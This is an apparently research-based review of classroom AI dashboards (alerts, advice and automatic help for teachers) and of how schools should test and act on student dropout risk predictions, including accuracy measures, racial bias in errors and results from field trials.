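None of the 2019 differences in the table was statistically significant. The experiment had about 18 teachers per dashboard, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Teachers with the plain mirroring display were also already right about most classes, which left little room for improvement.

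The type of dashboard did affect how teachers interpreted what they saw. The researchers scored the teachers' written explanations for four of the classes on a scale from 1 to 4. A score of 1 meant the teacher only described what the children did, and a 4 meant the teacher gave a reasoned judgement that also ruled out an alternative. Teachers with the advising dashboard scored higher than those with the mirroring one, and the type of dashboard accounted for 17% of the variation in scores, a large effect by the usual conventions. However, teachers with the mirroring dashboard cited more of the data as evidence.

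The advising dashboard displayed a ready-made explanation, and a teacher who repeated it in her own words would probably have scored well, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the advice made her think harder. If these teachers did repeat the explanation, that would also explain why they cited less of the data. Still, some added to the advice. When the note attributed a pair's trouble to fractions, they suggested that the two children might also be chatting or arguing, because the dashboard showed that they were talking a lot. One teacher pointed out that nobody could tell from the dashboard, which recorded how much the children talked but not what they said.

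In 2022, the teachers with the advising dashboard did significantly better than those with the mirroring one, by 0.85 classes, or about one standard deviation. They also reported much less effort and more confidence. Van Leeuwen and Rummel conclude that advice helps when teachers are short of time, which would explain why the first experiment found no benefit.

The table gives only weak support for that explanation. Everyone in the second experiment had 50 seconds, so we can judge the effect of time pressure only by comparing them with the first experiment's teachers, a different group tested years earlier. The advising dashboard's lead grew only a little, from 0.61 classes in 2019 to 0.85 in 2022. Teachers with the mirroring dashboard did no worse under the time limit than the earlier group did without one. The limit was also fairly mild, since the teachers in 2019 took about a minute on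 average and less by the end. Time pressure may well matter, but showing that would take a single experiment in which only some teachers have to hurry.

Designers also can't tell from the 2022 result whether to offer advice or just alerts. The advising dashboard marked the pair in trouble with an exclamation mark and explained the problem in a text box, so the exclamation mark alone could account for the better detection.

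The experiment's biggest limitation is that the exclamation mark always appeared beside the right pair. A teacher who followed it blindly would have scored 8 out of 8, so the experiment tested whether teachers use good advice and could not detect over-reliance. Higher confidence is welcome when the software is right, but it might have kept a teacher from looking further if the software had marked the wrong pair.

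### What teachers say about control

Before the second experiment, van Leeuwen and Rummel interviewed ten Dutch primary teachers and showed them four short picture stories, one for each level. The teachers generally accepted mirroring if it told them something they couldn't see for themselves. They disagreed about the other levels. One said that a dashboard took away part of a teacher's professionalism, and another did not want teachers to end up on "automatic dashboard pilot". Several wanted to know what the advice was based on before trusting it.

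Most of the ten teachers found it acceptable for the tool to intervene in the story they saw. In that story, a teacher is explaining something to one pair when the dashboard flags several others, and he switches on automatic help for those pairs so that he can finish his explanation. One of the ten said that a teacher shouldn't do this every time, but that it was good to have the option.

Van Leeuwen and Rummel attribute this to teachers wanting to control both the decisions and the classroom. In a quiet lesson, software that gives advice threatens their control of the decisions and offers little in return. When six students have their hands up, teachers are already losing control of the classroom and will give up some decisions to regain it.

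The teachers also worried that children might not learn to notice when they are stuck and ask for help if an alert brings the teacher over before the children realise they have a problem. Yet half thought automatic prompts could be good for the children, because each pair would have to discuss what to do with the prompt. These findings come from ten people's reactions to drawings, so they show what teachers might tolerate, and teachers may act differently in a real lesson.

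### Lumilo: alerts in a real classroom

The best evidence from real lessons comes from Lumilo, smart glasses for teachers whose students are working with an AI tutor. The tutor was Lynnette, which teaches students to solve linear equations. In *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, Holstein and Aleven (2021) describe how they and their colleagues designed and tested the glasses.

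A teacher wearing Lumilo sees symbols floating above the students' heads. A red question mark, for example, means the student is unlikely to master some skill without more help than the tutor can give. If the teacher selects the symbol, Lumilo shows which skills the student is struggling with and gives examples of recent errors. Teachers valued the examples because they could use them to second-guess the software's diagnosis. In terms of the four levels, Lynnette intervened with the students, while Lumilo alerted the teacher and gave some help with interpretation.

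The designers began by asking teachers what superpowers they would like to have in class. The teachers said they learn a great deal from faces and body language, so they wanted a tool that let them keep their eyes on the students. The designers therefore chose glasses instead of a tablet.

The designers wrote down how the tool was supposed to work as a chain of causes: the glasses show the teacher information, she spends her time differently, the student works differently, and the student learns more. They then tested the links in four pilot studies with 14 teachers and 304 students. In each pilot, they recorded how the teacher divided her time between students and checked whether it went where it seemed likely to help. They judged this by what they saw in class and by statistical models of how students learn with AI tutors, rather than assuming that teachers were right about which students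 needed them most. If the time was going to the wrong places, they changed the design. Most designers ask teachers whether they like a dashboard, which is far easier, but teachers can like a dashboard that directs them to the wrong students.

One case from the classroom observations shows why it helped to leave the response to the teacher. Lumilo alerted a teacher that a seventh-grader might be off task. The teacher knew this was unusual for the student and asked how things were going. The student had just been through a break-up, so the teacher offered a day off from maths. A system that acted on its own would probably have told the student to get back to work.

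For the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 18 middle-school classes, taught by eight teachers, to three conditions. In one, the teacher had no glasses and walked around the room as usual. In another, the teacher wore a reduced version of the glasses that could show any student's screen from a distance but gave no alerts or analysis. In the third, the teacher wore the full version of Lumilo. The researchers randomised each teacher's classes separately, so differences between teachers are unlikely to explain the results. Students took a 15-minute test before and after two lessons with Lynnette. Of the 343 students, 57 missed at least one day, which left 286 for the analysis.

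Students learned more when their teacher wore the full version of the glasses than when the teacher wore the reduced version or no glasses. The reduced version still produced part of the benefit, which could be because it let the teacher look at screens from across the room, or because students work harder when they think the teacher is watching.

With the full version, teachers spent much more of their time on students who had done badly on the first test. Those students improved more than similar students in the other two conditions, and the stronger students did neither better nor worse. In the other two conditions, the students who started ahead tended to gain most. In the pilots, a teacher's visit to a student lasted only about 24 seconds on average.

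Comparing the two kinds of glasses comes close to testing mirroring against alerting in a classroom, because both let the teacher see any student's work but only the full version pointed out who needed help. Van Leeuwen and Rummel cite a 2015 study by Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues with a similar result, in which teachers' feedback had a significant effect on students' achievement only when the dashboard gave alerts. However, the Lumilo experiment covered one topic over two lessons, and all eight teachers had taught maths for at least five years and had used AI tutors before. Lumilo's designers also ran the evaluation. An independent, term-long trial with ordinary tablets would be more informative for most schools.

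A dashboard can alert a teacher to a student, but the teacher decides how to respond. Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar (2020), in *How Teachers integrate Dashboards into their Feedback Practices*, observed 65 lessons in Dutch primary schools that used Snappet every day. Its dashboard shows each child's right and wrong answers and marks children who are not making progress with a red symbol. Some teachers used the dashboard in a single stretch of the lesson, and the comments it prompted were mostly personal, such as "you are doing fine", which do little for learning. Others went back and forth between the dashboard and the class, and their comments were more often about the task. More skilful teachers may be more likely both to keep returning to the dashboard and to comment on the task, so telling all teachers to check it more often might not change their feedback.

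### Live advice for tutors

Lumilo left teachers to decide what to say when they reached a student, whereas Tutor CoPilot uses a language model to advise tutors on what to say during live sessions. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports a trial with tutors of students from underserved communities. Students whose tutors had access to the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the lesson's topic. This figure includes every tutor who had access, whether or not they used the tool, so it is a fair estimate of what a tutoring company would gain by making it available.

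The benefit was larger for students of lower-rated tutors, at up to 9 percentage points. Tutors with access were also more likely to use strategies that build understanding, according to software that classified what they said to students. In interviews, tutors called the advice helpful but said its language did not always suit the student's grade.

The trial is encouraging evidence for advising, but a tutor already knows which student to help and can glance at a suggestion while the student thinks. Mr Hale would be reading it with 11 other pairs behind him. The result therefore supports advice on what to say to a student, but it isn't evidence about whether software should choose which student a teacher visits.

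Weaker tutors gained most from the advice, presumably because they had more to learn from it, but they are probably also the least able to tell when it is wrong. It is better to test the advice carefully before novices use it than to rely on them to catch its mistakes. Withholding it from them would lose most of the benefit.

### Letting teachers change the level

Van Leeuwen and Rummel recommend letting teachers turn the different levels on and off during a lesson, and some newer tools allow something similar. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a system for programming classes in which an AI assistant gives students feedback in one of four modes: Auto, Technical, Heuristic or Silent. The instructor's dashboard has a card for each student, coloured to show which mode is on. The instructor can change the mode for the whole class, for example by switching everyone to Auto halfway through so that the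 help adapts to each student's progress. The dashboard also alerts the instructor when a student has disliked three pieces of feedback on the same task. Any tool that intervenes should have an alert like this, because it concerns the AI's performance as much as the student's.

Teachers seem to want some choice over what they see. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) reports that teachers who set up chatbots for their classes preferred flags and summaries to reading every conversation, and wanted to open the full history only when something had been flagged. One warned that parents might object to teachers constantly watching their children. Showing teachers more is therefore not necessarily better, even if they could use the extra data. In *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026), six instructors liked a dashboard that summarised students'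 chats with an AI, but also asked for the class's common mistakes and for changes over time. Six people's opinions of a prototype are thin evidence, and neither paper shows that teachers make better decisions when they can adjust the tool. Few studies directly compare levels of assistance.

Teachers most want automatic help when the class is busiest, which is also when they have no time to look through a settings menu. They should be able to turn it on with a single button, and the tool should return to the lower level at the end of the lesson. Otherwise, a teacher who turns on automatic help for one busy lesson may leave it on for months.

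### Matching the level to the decision

The easiest factor to judge is how much time the teacher has. During a lesson, Mr Hale has only a few seconds to look at a screen, so he needs an alert, with the reason one tap away. On Friday afternoon, when he plans next week's groups, he has time to study a mirroring display or weigh the evidence for and against several explanations. A school could use different levels of assistance for these two jobs, even with the same data.

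Mr Hale should also weigh the harm of missing a pair who need help against the time lost on a needless visit. If nobody notices Ravi and Joan, they may stay stuck for the rest of the lesson. A needless visit to another pair takes perhaps 24 seconds, going by the Lumilo pilots, so ten would take about four minutes. The software should therefore raise an alert here even when it is fairly unsure, as long as there aren't so many alerts that Mr Hale stops looking at them. The dashboard should also keep the other pairs visible, because the software will miss some problems. In the 2019 experiment, teachers with alerts still opened the details of nearly four of the five pairs on average. With 12 pairs and a noisy room, they would probably check fewer.

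Higher stakes call for more caution about what the software does without the teacher. An automatic hint about fractions is a small risk, because a bad one wastes a minute and the teacher can correct it. But software should not move a pupil to a lower maths group on its own, however confident its prediction. Advice on such decisions also needs care, because a teacher may accept a recommendation she would not have reached herself.

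The hardest thing to judge is whether the teacher can check the advice. Mr Hale can test a note about fractions by walking over and asking a question. When he can't check so easily, the tool should at least show how it reached its conclusion. Park, Medhat and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Isolated Learners with Outcome-Independent Mediation of Feedback between Teachers and Students*, built a system that ranks the topics of a university course by how much attention they need and keeps a record of the reasons. It gives each topic a priority of

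0.7R + 0.2D + 0.1F

where R is the share of students who seem to have difficulty with the topic, D is the gap between that share and the difficulty that students report themselves, and F measures the instructors' unresolved concerns. In a trial on a graduate AI course, three of the five highest-ranked topics matched concerns that instructors had raised in interviews. But F had a single value, 0.22, for the whole course. It added 0.022 to every topic and so had no effect on the order. An instructor who saw only the ranking might assume that her concerns had helped to shape it, whereas one who could see the workings would find out that they hadn't.

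Some teachers will need help to make use of such a record. In *Primary School Teacher Perspectives on Effective Dashboard Use in the Classroom*, van Kessel, Molenaar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 Dutch primary teachers who used dashboards every day. The teachers stressed that they needed data skills, teaching knowledge and support from the school. Mirroring requires the most of teachers, and those who can't interpret the display get little from it while having another screen to watch. This is a problem for the common view that mirroring is the safe choice because it leaves everything to the teacher.

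A tool should use alerts for decisions that teachers make during a lesson, add advice when they can check it on the spot, and act by itself only when they can see and undo its mistakes before the lesson ends. For slower decisions, it should show the evidence and leave the conclusion to the teacher. Moderate evidence, mainly from the Lumilo experiment, supports using alerts rather than plain displays. The evidence that advice is better than an alert alone is weak for classroom teachers, though Tutor CoPilot makes this benefit plausible. Limiting automatic action, showing evidence without a recommendation and letting teachers switch levels are supported only by argument and by what small groups of teachers say they want.

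## Checking a risk prediction before teachers see it

In the dashboard experiments, the exclamation mark always appeared beside the right pair of children. A real risk model flags some students wrongly, and Mrs Dunne can't find out which ones until June. Somebody therefore has to check the model on earlier students, whose results are already known, before she sees its scores.

### From records to a red name

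The simplest early warning is a rule that a school can apply with a spreadsheet. *Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale* (Christie, Jarratt and colleagues, 2019) describes the common version, in which a school sets thresholds for attendance, behaviour and course performance, then helps the students who fall on the wrong side of the most thresholds. Christie and colleagues promote a more complex system but concede that simple rules are easier to audit. Allensworth, writing about Chicago's early warning indicators, adds that attendance and effort in class are closely tied to graduation and are among the things schools can most easily change.

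A statistical model uses weights instead. The supplier collects the records of past students, together with an outcome such as whether each one passed the year, and a computer finds the weights that best fit those outcomes. In logistic regression, a common method, the formula is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where each x is something in the student's record, each b is its weight, and a is a constant. Suppose a is −3, each day absent adds 0.1 and each failed test adds 0.8. Tess has missed 14 days and failed three tests, so her total is 0.8 and her risk is 0.69. The school's threshold is 0.6, so her name turns red. Without the ten days she spent at home with a broken wrist, her risk would be 0.45 and she would not be flagged.

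Other methods are harder to follow by hand. The Connecticut State Department of Education's *Early Indication Tool* uses a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees, each built from part of the data. A flexible model like this can overfit, performing well on the data used to build it but badly on other students. Small districts may have too few past students to build a model at all. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) notes that some borrow data from other districts, whose students may be different.

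### Errors that start in the data

Missing records can cause errors in a prediction. Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, built models for Virginia's community colleges, where first-term students have no college marks. They entered zeros for the missing values and added a variable to show that the student was new. Without that variable, the model would have treated new students like students whose grade average really was zero.

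The predicted outcome can also be a poor substitute for what the school cares about. One of the Virginia models, which predicts whether a student will complete a course, counts a D as a failure because some programmes don't accept one, even though a D earns credit. A model of on-time graduation likewise puts a student who graduates a year late in the same category as one who drops out.

Leakage is harder to spot. It happens when a model is built with information that nobody would have on the day of the prediction. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) lists common examples, such as final grade averages and the total number of terms a student enrolled for. A past student with only two terms on record probably left, so a model that uses this total looks accurate in testing. It will do much worse with a current student who has two terms on record because she is in her second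 term.

Courses and policies change too. If Mrs Dunne's school replaces its June exam with coursework, absences may no longer predict failure as well as they did. This loss of accuracy over time is called drift. It is hard to avoid when outcomes take years, because a model that predicts graduation within six years can be trained only on students who started at least six years ago.

### Choosing the threshold

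A school can judge the flags by precision and recall, and by two further measures. For a model that predicts who will not graduate, the formulas are:

- precision = students correctly flagged ÷ all students flagged
- recall = students correctly flagged ÷ all students who will not graduate
- false-positive rate = students wrongly flagged ÷ all students who will graduate
- calibration: of the students given a risk of s, a share s do not graduate, for every value of s

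In a hypothetical district of 1,000 students, 100 will not graduate. The district can choose between two thresholds for the same model. The looser one has 70% recall and a 15% false-positive rate, and the stricter one has 50% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Wrongly flagged | 135 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
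| All flagged | 205 | 95 |
| Missed | 30 | 50 |
| Precision | 34% | 53% |

If staff can support 100 students, the stricter threshold suits them better. The looser one would flag 205 students for those 100 places, and choosing among them at random would reach about 34 of the students who need help, compared with 50 under the stricter threshold. The looser threshold makes sense if the district can pay for 105 more places or offer every flagged student something cheap, such as a phone call. Even then, only 20 of the 110 extra students it flags would fail to graduate.

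A better model could also find those 20 students, but it would need a precision of 74% to do so with 95 flags. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that expanding capacity usually does more good than improving predictions. The exceptions are when the system explains almost none or almost all of the differences in outcomes.

Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is a poor way to judge a risk prediction. The stricter threshold is 90.5% accurate, but flagging nobody would be 90% accurate. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) cites an earlier model that predicted final grades with about 94% accuracy by week 6. That may be excellent or nearly worthless, depending on how many students were going to fail.

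### Is the complex model worth having?

A school that already tracks attendance and failed courses needs to know what a more complex model would add. In the largest comparison here, *Bringing Transparency to Predictive Analytics*, Bird, Castleman and colleagues tested six kinds of model in Virginia. They used the records of 331,254 students to predict who would earn a college credential within six years, according to *Big Data on Campus*, their own summary in Education Next.

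The main measure was the c-statistic, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen graduate a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ordinary linear regression reached 0.88, and XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method, reached 0.90. At a college with 33,000 students, linear regression would make 27,119 correct predictions, and XGBoost would make 681 more.

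Better data made a bigger difference than a better algorithm. Linear regression scored 0.76 when the researchers used each past student's whole record. The score rose to 0.81 when they shortened those records to resemble current students' records, and to 0.88 when they added more detail, such as marks for each term.

*Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) found that no machine-learning method beat logistic regression at predicting literacy and numeracy results in Australian schools. *Beyond Early Warning Indicators* (Sansone, 2019) found that the sparse early warning systems many American schools use give poor results, and that machine learning with more of the ninth-grade data is more precise. But this comparison changes both the data and the method, so it doesn't show that a school needs the complex method. More data about individuals doesn't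 always help much either. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that using information about schools and districts to target help could work about as well as using individual scores.

Teachers can also make predictions, with little effort. Among American students whom a national survey followed from 1988 to 2000, a model predicted who would go to college more accurately than teachers did. It remained accurate for students about whom teachers were unsure or disagreed. This favours models, but college entry is a different outcome from failing a year, and the data are old. Mrs Dunne also knows about the broken wrist. Before she sees any scores, the school should ask her to write down which students she expects to fail, because the scores would influence her answers.

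All these comparisons need to use the same students, date and number of flags. According to *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026), reported differences between dropout models may come from how researchers tested them rather than from any real advantage.

### Equally accurate models, different students

The Virginia researchers also found that their models often identified different students as at risk. Only 60% of the students rated high-risk by linear regression were also rated high-risk by XGBoost. If a college gave 100 support places to the students ranked most at risk, switching from one model to the other would change about 40 of the recipients.

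Simple models ranked students more similarly than complex ones did. Of the students linear regression placed in the riskiest tenth, logistic regression placed 86% there too. A neural network placed half of the students from a random forest's riskiest tenth in a different tenth.

Models can be about equally accurate and still make their mistakes on different people. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes this as a general problem in statistics and cites earlier work that calls it a "crisis of justifiability". If Tess loses a study place to another student because the school bought one product instead of another, the school will find it hard to explain to her parents why that was fair. Each model is still much better than chance, so the scores have some use, but because the models disagree, a school shouldn't treat small differences in rank as differences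 between students.

### Errors by racial group

A model can also make more mistakes about some groups than others. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, studied this with a national survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. They used 27 common predictors, including grades, family background and race, to predict which of those who had attended four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree. They fitted four kinds of model, which were right about 77% of the time, averaged over 30 random splits of the data.

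The table gives the error rates for their random forest. Because the report treats not graduating as the outcome to flag, the false-positive rate is the share of graduates the model wrongly predicted would not graduate.

| Group | False-positive rate | Non-graduates the model missed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 19% | 33% |

The model wrongly flagged more of the Black and Hispanic students who went on to graduate, and it failed to flag far more of the White and Asian students who did not. The missed students lose out if a flag brings useful help, while the wrongly flagged students are harmed if it leads an adviser to steer them away from a demanding course. The researchers tried four techniques for reducing bias, and none removed the gaps entirely.

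Bird, Castleman and Song reached an apparently opposite conclusion in Virginia. They modelled course completion and supposed that a college would flag the 30% of students with the lowest predicted chance of success. Of those flagged, 53.8% of the White students completed the course, compared with 47.2% of the Black students. The flagged Black students were therefore at greater risk, and some Black students just above the cut-off would have missed out on help while White students at lower risk received it. The researchers note that if they had judged the same model by its false-positive rate, they would have concluded that it overestimated the risk for Black students.

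Leaving race out of the model does not remove the bias. Education Next reports that leaving it out made almost no difference to accuracy in Virginia, because grades and other records are correlated with race. In the later study, Bird and colleagues found that adding race reduced the bias in the course model but increased it in their model of degree completion. The bias was also more than twice as large among new students as among returning ones, which suggests that missing records were part of the cause.

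Broad categories can also hide differences. *Identifying Indicators to Support Educational Attainment for Different Groups of English Learners* (2025) followed students in Chicago and found that current reporting hides high achievement among some groups of English learners.

### Why the measures conflict

If one group of students fails more often than another, a model generally cannot be calibrated for both groups and also have equal error rates for both. Suppose there are two groups of 100 students, a model gives each student a risk of either 0.6 or 0.1, and the school flags those with 0.6.

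| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who fail | 20 | 40 |
| Given a risk of 0.6 | 20, of whom 12 fail | 60, of whom 36 fail |
| Given a risk of 0.1 | 80, of whom 8 fail | 40, of whom 4 fail |
| Recall | 12 of 20, or 60% | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | 8 of 80, or 10% | 24 of 60, or 40% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, because in each group 60% of students with a score of 0.6 fail and 10% of those with 0.1 fail. But a student in Group B who will pass is four times as likely to be flagged as one in Group A. A larger share of Group B has to get the higher score because a larger share fails, and 40% of students with that score pass.

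The general relationship is

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × b / (1 − b)

where b is the share of the group that fails. If precision and recall are the same in both groups but b is different, the false-positive rates must differ. The conflict disappears only if the groups fail at the same rate or the model makes no mistakes. A school could set a higher threshold for Group B, but then it would treat two students with the same risk differently. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) likewise notes that the two kinds of fairness are not always attainable together.

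The school therefore has to decide which error matters most based on what the flag does. If the flag is used to allocate scarce study places, the school should look mainly at recall and at whether flagged students in each group are at similar risk. It should give more weight to the false-positive rate if a flag could lead to a student losing an opportunity.

### What to require from a supplier

The school should set its limits before it sees the results, because it will be tempted to excuse a disappointing figure once it has chosen a product.

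| Check | What to ask for | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outcome | Every input, with the date it becomes available, and the exact outcome | Any input would be unavailable on the day of the prediction, or the outcome is not one the school wants to prevent |
| Later students | Results for students who started after those used to build the model | The supplier can't provide them, or precision and recall fall below the school's limits |
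| Simple alternatives | How many failing students the model, a simple rule and teachers each find with the same number of flags | The model finds no more than the best alternative |
| Calibration | Predicted and actual failure rates for each band of scores | The gaps are larger than chance would explain |
| Groups | Recall, false-positive rate and calibration for each group, with margins of error | The error that matters most is clearly worse for one group, and the supplier can't correct it |
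| Stability | The share of flagged students who stay flagged under another reasonable model | More than a third of the names change and the school plans to allocate help by score alone |

The limit of a third is a matter of judgement, and the Virginia comparison would not meet it. A school could still use such a model to draw up a longer list, and staff who know the students could then choose whom to help.

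A supplier should build the model only from intakes earlier than the one it is tested on, as Bird and colleagues did. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) held out each intake of engineering students in turn and built the model from the others, to imitate real use. This is better than mixing all the years together, but for most intakes the model was still built partly from later students.

The school should also ask for counts as well as percentages, so that it can check the arithmetic. *CAPIRE* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, reports a precision of 68%, a recall of 73% and an accuracy of 89% for 1,343 first-semester students, 12% of whom dropped out. With that precision and recall, the model would make about 98 mistakes, and its accuracy would be about 93%. At least one of the published figures must therefore be wrong or mislabelled.

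A single school may have too few failing students to measure a model's accuracy precisely. If 20 students failed last year and the model flagged 14 of them, its recall was 70%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. For one ethnic group within that year, there may be too few students to give a useful estimate. The school can combine several years or work with similar schools, and it should treat a result it can't measure as unknown rather than as a pass. Once the model is in use, the school should repeat the checks every year and switch the flags off if a simple rule does as well.

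Teachers should not see a risk score until the model has outperformed both a simple rule and the teachers' own forecasts on later students, and errors have been reported for each group. The comparison should use the number of flags that staff can act on. The evidence for comparing models with simpler methods and checking groups separately is fairly strong, though much of it comes from American colleges rather than schools. The evidence for using teachers' forecasts as a benchmark is much weaker, and the exact stopping points are a matter of judgement.

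## Acting on a risk prediction

If the risk model has passed its checks and Tess's name is red on Mrs Dunne's class list, Tess benefits only if somebody notices and offers her help that works. Few field trials of risk predictions in schools and universities have found clear gains for students, even when the predictions were accurate.

### What schools did with early warnings

One of the largest trials tested the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), which combines software with a way of organising staff. A team in each school uses a tool that flags students by their attendance, suspensions, grades and credits. The team interprets the flags, assigns students to support and follows their progress. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 37 American high schools to adopt EWIMS in 2014/15 and 36 to carry on as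 usual for that year. The trial covered 37,671 students in their first or second year of high school.

| After one year | EWIMS schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed one or more courses | 21% | 26% |
| Had a low grade average | 17% | 19% |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. They are worth having, since four percentage points amounts to about 750 fewer students with serious absence in the EWIMS schools. But the system is meant to help students graduate, and students in those schools were no more likely to be on track to do so.

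Few schools ran EWIMS as its designers intended. REL Midwest, the research laboratory behind the trial, reports in its summary *A rigorous impact study found the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System* that eight schools stopped using it during the year and only two implemented the full model at a moderate or high level. Staff had too little time, new team members had to catch up when colleagues left, and schools struggled to import their data.

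It is also unclear why absence and course failure fell. Faria and colleagues found that EWIMS schools were more likely than the other schools to have a dedicated team for students at risk, but these schools did not review data more often or offer a different number or type of interventions. Perhaps the teams gave the same help to better-chosen students. The trial cannot confirm this, so another school would not know which part of EWIMS to copy.

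From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to label every middle school student as low, moderate or high risk at the start of each school year. School staff could see the labels online, and counsellors mainly used them to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. Perdomo and colleagues checked the website's records for 2018 to 2021 and found that staff in about two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year. The state advised schools to start with the high-risk students, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did.

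Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the high-risk label with a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just on either side of the threshold. A student with a predicted 75% chance of graduating on time got a high-risk label, while one with 76% got a moderate one. These students are nearly identical, so if those with the high-risk label graduate more often, the likely cause is the label and any help it brought.

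The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval -2 to 11.6), so it may have helped a good deal or done nothing. The analysis included only districts that logged in at least once a year, so the weak result can't be explained by the roughly one-third of districts that ignored the website. The estimate applies only to students near the threshold and provides little evidence about those at much higher risk.

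Most high-risk labels were also false alarms, since just under 70% of the eighth-graders who received one graduated on time, compared with 97% of those labelled low-risk. Some may have graduated because the label led to extra help, but an effect of 4.8 percentage points would account for only about five students in 100. *False Alarm* (Feathers, 2023), an investigation for the news site The Markup, reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time, and that it was wrong more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White students.

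Perdomo and colleagues found a different racial disparity. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students had scores of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A lower score means a higher predicted risk, so White students would have had priority for help. Both findings can be true because the groups have different overall graduation rates.

### What counsellors and tutors did

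Universities usually send predictions to one member of staff who is responsible for the student, so the results should be easier to interpret. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised field experiment at a large Dutch university. An early warning system gave student counsellors risk information about individual first-year students so that they could step in before a student dropped out. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but counselling that used it neither reduced dropout nor improved academic performance. The researchers suggest that counsellors might also need feedback they can act on and recommendations on how to counsel students.

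A more favourable result comes from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution whose OU Analyse system predicts each week whether a student will submit the next assignment. *Empowering online teachers through predictive learning analytics* (Herodotou, Hlosta and colleagues, 2019) studied 559 teachers on 15 undergraduate courses, 189 of whom had access to the predictions. Students did best when their teachers looked at the predictions in 10% to 40% of the weeks (about 3 to 13 weeks of a 32-week course) and intervened with flagged students. These students performed significantly better than the same teachers' students had the year before, when the teachers had no predictions.

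Comparing teachers with themselves is sensible, because keen teachers may get better results with or without predictions. But the teachers chose how often to look at the predictions, and a teacher who had more time for her students one year might have both logged in more and taught better. The group with better results also combines looking with intervening, so the result does not show that looking itself helped.

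Tutors at the same university were less enthusiastic. For *Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?*, Olney, Walker and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 science and technology tutors who had used a dashboard with these predictions in 2017/18. The dashboard showed a red, amber or green light for each student's next assignment, alongside past marks and a graph of weekly clicks on the course website. The tutors found the marks and clicks more useful than the predictions. They interpreted the lights in different ways, and did not think the dashboard had contributed much to how they supported students.

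These tutors worked part-time from home and kept in touch with students by phone, email and tutorials. A tutor can ask a student why she has stopped opening the course website, but a red light gives the tutor much less to talk about. This may be why the tutors preferred the plain data, though some may also have distrusted a prediction when they could not see how it was made.

### Trials that contacted students

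Recent studies focus on what happens after a student is flagged as at risk. In *Keeping an Eye on Students*, Berens, Henao and colleagues (2026) evaluated warning emails sent to students at a German university who had a high predicted chance of dropping out. The average effect was not statistically significant. Students who had previously been active, particularly outside science and technology, registered for up to two fewer exams and got slightly better grades. Inactive students did not respond, and the probability of dropout rose slightly in more structured programmes.

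The emails went straight to the students, so this was closer to the "intervening" level of dashboard than to decision support for a teacher. They also cost very little, and a school might reasonably hope for more from a conversation. Curtin University in Australia tested something closer to a conversation in a randomised trial, in which staff contacted first-year students at risk of failing or withdrawing and offered them flexible advice. Students at medium risk became more likely to withdraw, and those at high risk, who had almost entirely disengaged, did not benefit.

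The university suggests that the support helped medium-risk students make better-informed decisions. That may be true, since a student who leaves the wrong course early can save a year and some fees. But a call from the university might also have persuaded students that they were going to fail. The increase in withdrawals is consistent with both explanations, and only a follow-up of what those students did next could distinguish between them.

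*Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) compared students who received AI-guided support with similar students who did not, and found that the supported students failed fewer courses, although the support did little to speed up their degrees. Matching students on their records gives weaker evidence than assigning help at random, because students who accept help may be more determined in ways the records don't show.

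Even running a trial can be difficult. Ho and colleagues (2026) review an Australian attempt to randomise support for at-risk second- and third-year commerce students during 2024. They treat the trial as unsuccessful, and the team running it had trouble getting the data in the first semester. If a team set up for the purpose had this trouble, a busy school may too.

Many of the larger studies are old. The EWIMS trial took place in 2014/15, the Wisconsin graduation data end in 2021, and the Open University results date from before 2020. Models may have improved since then, but better models alone would probably not fix the problem, because the Dutch predictions were already accurate and did not reduce dropout.

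### Why an accurate flag may change nothing

If Mrs Dunne's school uses flags for a year and just as many students fail as before, she and her colleagues may already have known who was struggling. Or perhaps nobody looked at the flags, or staff looked but had no time to act. The school may have given help that does not work, or given it after the student had fallen too far behind.

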